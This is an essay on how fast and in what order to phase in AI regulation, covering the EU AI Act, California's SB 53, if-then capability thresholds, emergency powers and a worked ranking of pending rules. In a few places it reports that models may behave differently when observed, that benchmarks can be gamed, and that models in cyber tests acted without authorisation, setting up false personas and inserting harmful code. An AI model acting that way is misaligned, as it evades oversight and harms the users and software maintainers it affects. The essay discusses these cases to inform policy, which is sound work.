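EU legislators dropped the readiness trigger for high-risk AI to provide legal certainty. They could have kept most of that certainty by adding a minimum notice period to a fixed date. For example, the rules could start on 2 December 2027 or nine months after the main standards come out, whichever is later, but no later than 2 December 2028. If the standards came out in June 2027, the rules would start in March 2028 without another amendment. The weakness is that companies subject to the rules help write the standards, and they would gain up to a year's delay by working slowly. Duties that don't need a standard,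 such as keeping logs, should therefore start on 2 December 2027.

Phasing in rules by company size spreads out the demand for auditors' and regulators' time. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors began checking the internal financial controls of large American listed companies in late 2004. Regulators kept postponing these audits for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. A later deadline for small firms can easily become a permanent exemption, and some firms will stay small to keep it. In France, where several employer duties begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49.

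A company's size is also a poor guide to the danger of its AI. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with high revenue, but a young company with little revenue can train an equally capable model if investors pay for the computing power.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set many of the new surveillance powers to expire after about four years. It renewed most of them, some several times, but three lapsed in March 2020 because politicians couldn't agree on changes. Neither the renewals nor the lapse seems to have been a judgment on whether the powers worked.

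Review clauses are gentler, but the review can come too early. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate parts of the law by August 2028. If that date still stands, the rules for listed high-risk systems will have applied for eight months by then, and those for products will have only just started to apply. Legislators could avoid this by timing reviews from the date the rules start to apply rather than from adoption.

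*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI controls every three or six months. The paper doesn't test its framework, and Anthropic found three months too short for its own evaluations. But frequent reviews do less harm than frequent revisions, as long as officials feel free to conclude that nothing needs to change.

Letting an agency change a number in a rule is the fastest way to keep the rule current. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk unless Parliament or the member states object. In California a state department can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. In both cases, officials can only adjust the measure that legislators chose. Xavier points out that recent gains have also come from training after the main run and from giving models more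 computing time to answer, so a threshold based only on the main training run will miss some capable models.

Companies may also object to thresholds that change. "It's hard to build when there's a moving target", said Mark Pincus, an investor who has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The article is about the US government deciding case by case who could use the strongest models. A threshold that changes at most once a year, with six months' notice, would be much easier to plan for than case-by-case decisions.

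### Principles before details

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting frontier AI regulation with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and adding detailed rules over time. They think that precise rules encourage box-ticking and, as Obidzinski and Deffains also think, can go out of date quickly.

In the first stage, regulators and independent evaluators would closely monitor how developers follow the principles, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work in the developers' offices. Some duties can be specific from the start, such as reporting a set list of information about a model. Others, such as preventing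 misuse, should stay general for now because the best methods keep changing.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of them fail. The two that matter most for pacing are that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and well funded. A ten-person company selling hiring software doesn't have that kind of money, and the AI Act's broad duties left such companies waiting for standards.

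If regulators start with principles, the details they add later count as maintenance and should be easier to absorb. But a regulator with broad principles and wide discretion can change what it expects without visibly changing a rule, as staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did for years. A company that faces a new interpretation at every inspection has no application dates to plan around. AI regulators could prevent this by requiring their staff to justify each new interpretation in writing, as the NRC's backfitting rule does.

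### Evidence before restrictions

Others would start with transparency and incident reporting, so that legislators have evidence when they consider stricter duties. After California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report on frontier AI policy recommended transparency about safety practices, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The group's three leaders, with Rishi Bommasani and others, argued in *Science* that year that AI policy should help to produce evidence as well as use it. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which covers many of the same topics as the report.

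Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose a similar order in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but are more suspicious of calls for evidence. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as by requiring them to keep records. Not knowing enough about the risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing knowledge.

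They propose 15 process goals, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of them, while Britain and the United States met one each.

They also explain why governments won't get the evidence just by waiting. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents might be used against them in court. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, careful developers would have an advantage. I expect some staff would respond by writing blander reports, so auditors should interview people as well as read files.

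They answer the objection about workload by pointing out that the big developers have already promised to do the most demanding items. That is fair for those developers, but paperwork can be heavy, as the NRC's letters to nuclear companies showed. A government that adopted all 15 goals at once would create plenty of overlap by itself.

The bigger gap in this approach is that nobody says what evidence would justify starting the next stage. In a related criticism, Casper and colleagues argue that the four research and policy milestones in a 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues were so vague that existing work could already count as meeting them. They add that five of the paper's seventeen authors had industry ties not disclosed in it.

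By June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already arguing that transparency was no longer enough and calling for binding regulation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic also believes it would lose too much by pausing alone, so it has a commercial reason to want rules that bind its rivals.

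### Duties that start with a capability

If-then commitments decide the next stage in advance by setting out a duty that applies once a given capability appears. Developers' safety frameworks already work this way. Xavier proposes a similar system for public bodies, in which a specified capability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

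OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and introduced new safety practices after warning in early August 2026 about the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, it said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that it would release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's response took less than a month, compared with eight months for the EU's postponement.

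But OpenAI wrote the condition, judged whether its own model met it and chose the consequence. Anthropic argued that same month that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if developers followed the safeguards in its report. A law could set the same consequence for every developer, but it would still depend on the tests. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that developers could game any benchmarks that regulation relied on. Models may also distort the results if they behave differently when observed.

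If-then rules also need a warning stage, because no company can build secure containment in the week its model crosses a threshold. A better law would set two thresholds, requiring companies to prepare safeguards at the lower one and have them running at the higher one. Companies could then do most of the work of adapting before the hazard arrived.

### The case for speed

All of these proposals assume there is time for a first stage and a second, which many people at the leading developers doubt. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and outsiders can't check the tests they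 described, but they were in a position to know, and a slowdown would probably cost many of them money.

The debate inside the companies is partly about keeping the strongest models for internal use. Many AI rules first apply when a company puts a product on the market, so they would not cover a model used only inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need permission for that use.

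Hazards can also appear within months. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI models did something unauthorised during cyber tests. Among other things, models tried to set up false personas on the internet and to slip harmful code into open-source software. Legislators who began drafting a bill in the spring would have had to rethink it by August.

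If some possible harms are irreversible, waiting for proof means accepting them. Casper and colleagues illustrate how a good record can mislead with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that a measure that would have worked early may fail once markets have settled around a technology. The argument is theoretical and comes from research on university dropouts, but the history of car traffic and social media makes it plausible. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

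In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think human and organisational change will set the speed more than AI's capabilities will. They write that slowing things down can gain valuable time, but that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, as with the resistance to self-driving cars. They would rather reform the institutions. For example, they ask whether drug testing could become faster, while others accept that clinical trials take years.

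If they are right, legislators have more time to write rules on hiring software or medical devices than the lab employees fear, since employers and hospitals adopt new tools slowly. But slow adoption doesn't help with hazards inside a developer's own systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any customer had changed its way of working. So the two sides disagree less than it seems, and a legislature can reasonably move fast on containment and more slowly on hiring.

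### Time to absorb as a lobbying argument

Companies that want no rule at all can also ask for more time. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They print a 1965 statement to Congress on tobacco next to a 2024 letter against a California AI bill, and it is hard to tell which is which. The resemblance is a good reason to check the later request, though it doesn't show that the request is wrong.

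The checks can be as simple as asking which task takes the time and whether the company is waiting for somebody else. Medical device makers held up by the shortage of notified bodies would have passed this test. By contrast, many American hospitals that weren't ready for Stage 2 of the electronic records programme caught up once the deadline arrived. Regulators should therefore give extra time for a bottleneck they can measure, and ask for something in return, such as a signed agreement with an assessor by a certain date.

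Moving quickly can also favour big companies, as Madison warned, because a large developer can hire lawyers for five new rules more easily than a startup can. That somebody benefits from a delay doesn't settle whether to delay, because somebody usually benefits from moving quickly too.

### A fast route for urgent hazards

Regulators can make some changes faster than others, and many already have a separate route for emergencies. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 planes of that type until airlines had inspected them. The agency's ordinary safety directives go through months of public consultation.

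The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency standard that applies immediately if workers face grave danger, but is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. Courts can limit this power, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule that would have made large employers require COVID-19 vaccination or regular tests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a similar power to ask developers of general-purpose AI models to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

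Officials are tempted to use faster procedures for routine matters, as NRC staff did with the lighter procedure for single plants. An emergency AI rule should therefore address only one hazard and expire after a few months unless the regulator replaces it through the normal procedure. When it issues the rule, the regulator should also publish its decision about which other change will be delayed.

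### A worked ranking

Suppose a regulator has five pending changes that need 30 months of staff work in total. Its staff can do 12 months of work a year, enough for two average-sized changes. The numbers below are invented. "Harm" means the damage done each month without the rule, and the weight doubles the harm where the damage is irreversible.

| Change | Harm per month | Irreversible? | Weight | Months of work | Needs first |
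|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 2 | No | 2 | 3 | |
| Containment of models during tests | 2 | Yes | 4 | 9 | |
| Standard for measuring bias | 0 | | 0 | 6 | |
| Audits of hiring software | 6 | No | 6 | 6 | Bias standard |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 2 | No | 2 | 6 | |

The rules can't be ordered by weight alone, because the hiring audits have the highest weight and auditors can't do them until the bias standard exists.

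A better method comes from factory scheduling. In 1956 Wayne Smith proved that a machine keeps total weighted waiting time lowest by doing the jobs with the highest weight per month of work first. By this rule, incident reports come first at 2/3 (0.67). The bias standard and the audits, which have to count as one job, are second at 6/12 (0.5), followed by containment at 4/9 (0.44) and labels at 2/6 (0.33).

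The next table shows the month in which the regulator finishes each change. The total is the sum of each rule's weight times the months people wait for it.

| Change | Highest weight first | Highest weight per month of work first | After a model escapes | With an emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 18 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Bias standard | 30 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Hiring audits | 6, but usable only from 30 | 15 | 24 | 16 |
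| Containment | 15 | 24 | 9 | Order in 1, full rule in 25 |
| Labels | 24 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Total harm | 324 | 252 | 408 | 282 |

Incident reports come first because they are quick, though they prevent little harm directly. The calculation understates their value because the reports would also improve the guesses about the other four.

Suppose a model escapes during a test before the work begins, and the regulator raises its estimate of the monthly harm from poor containment from 2 to 10. With the doubling, containment's weight becomes 20 and its score 2.2, which moves it from fourth place to first. Keeping the old order would bring the total to 636. Moving containment to the front would cut the total to 408 but delay the hiring audits by nine months.

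An emergency order could avoid most of that delay. If the regulator can write one in a month and it removes four fifths of the danger, the weight of containment falls back to 4, its value before the escape. The original sequence is then best again, and everything else arrives just one month late. If the emergency order removed only half the danger, the full containment rule would still have to go first, and the total would be 348.

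The companies' timetable differs from the regulator's. In the original order, frontier developers would get the containment rule in month 24 and the labelling rule in month 30. If they need a year to adapt to the containment rule, they would still be doing so when the labelling rule arrived. Starting the labelling rule six months later would prevent this overlap and add only 12 to the total. If doubling the staff halved the time each job took, the total would fall from 252 to 126, a larger reduction than any reordering would achieve.

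The order depends heavily on the factor for irreversible harm. With a factor above 2.25, containment moves ahead of the bias standard and the audits even if no model has escaped, and above 3 it goes first. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years would choose a factor far above 3, while someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues might keep it near 2. Publishing the factor would at least let people argue about it directly.
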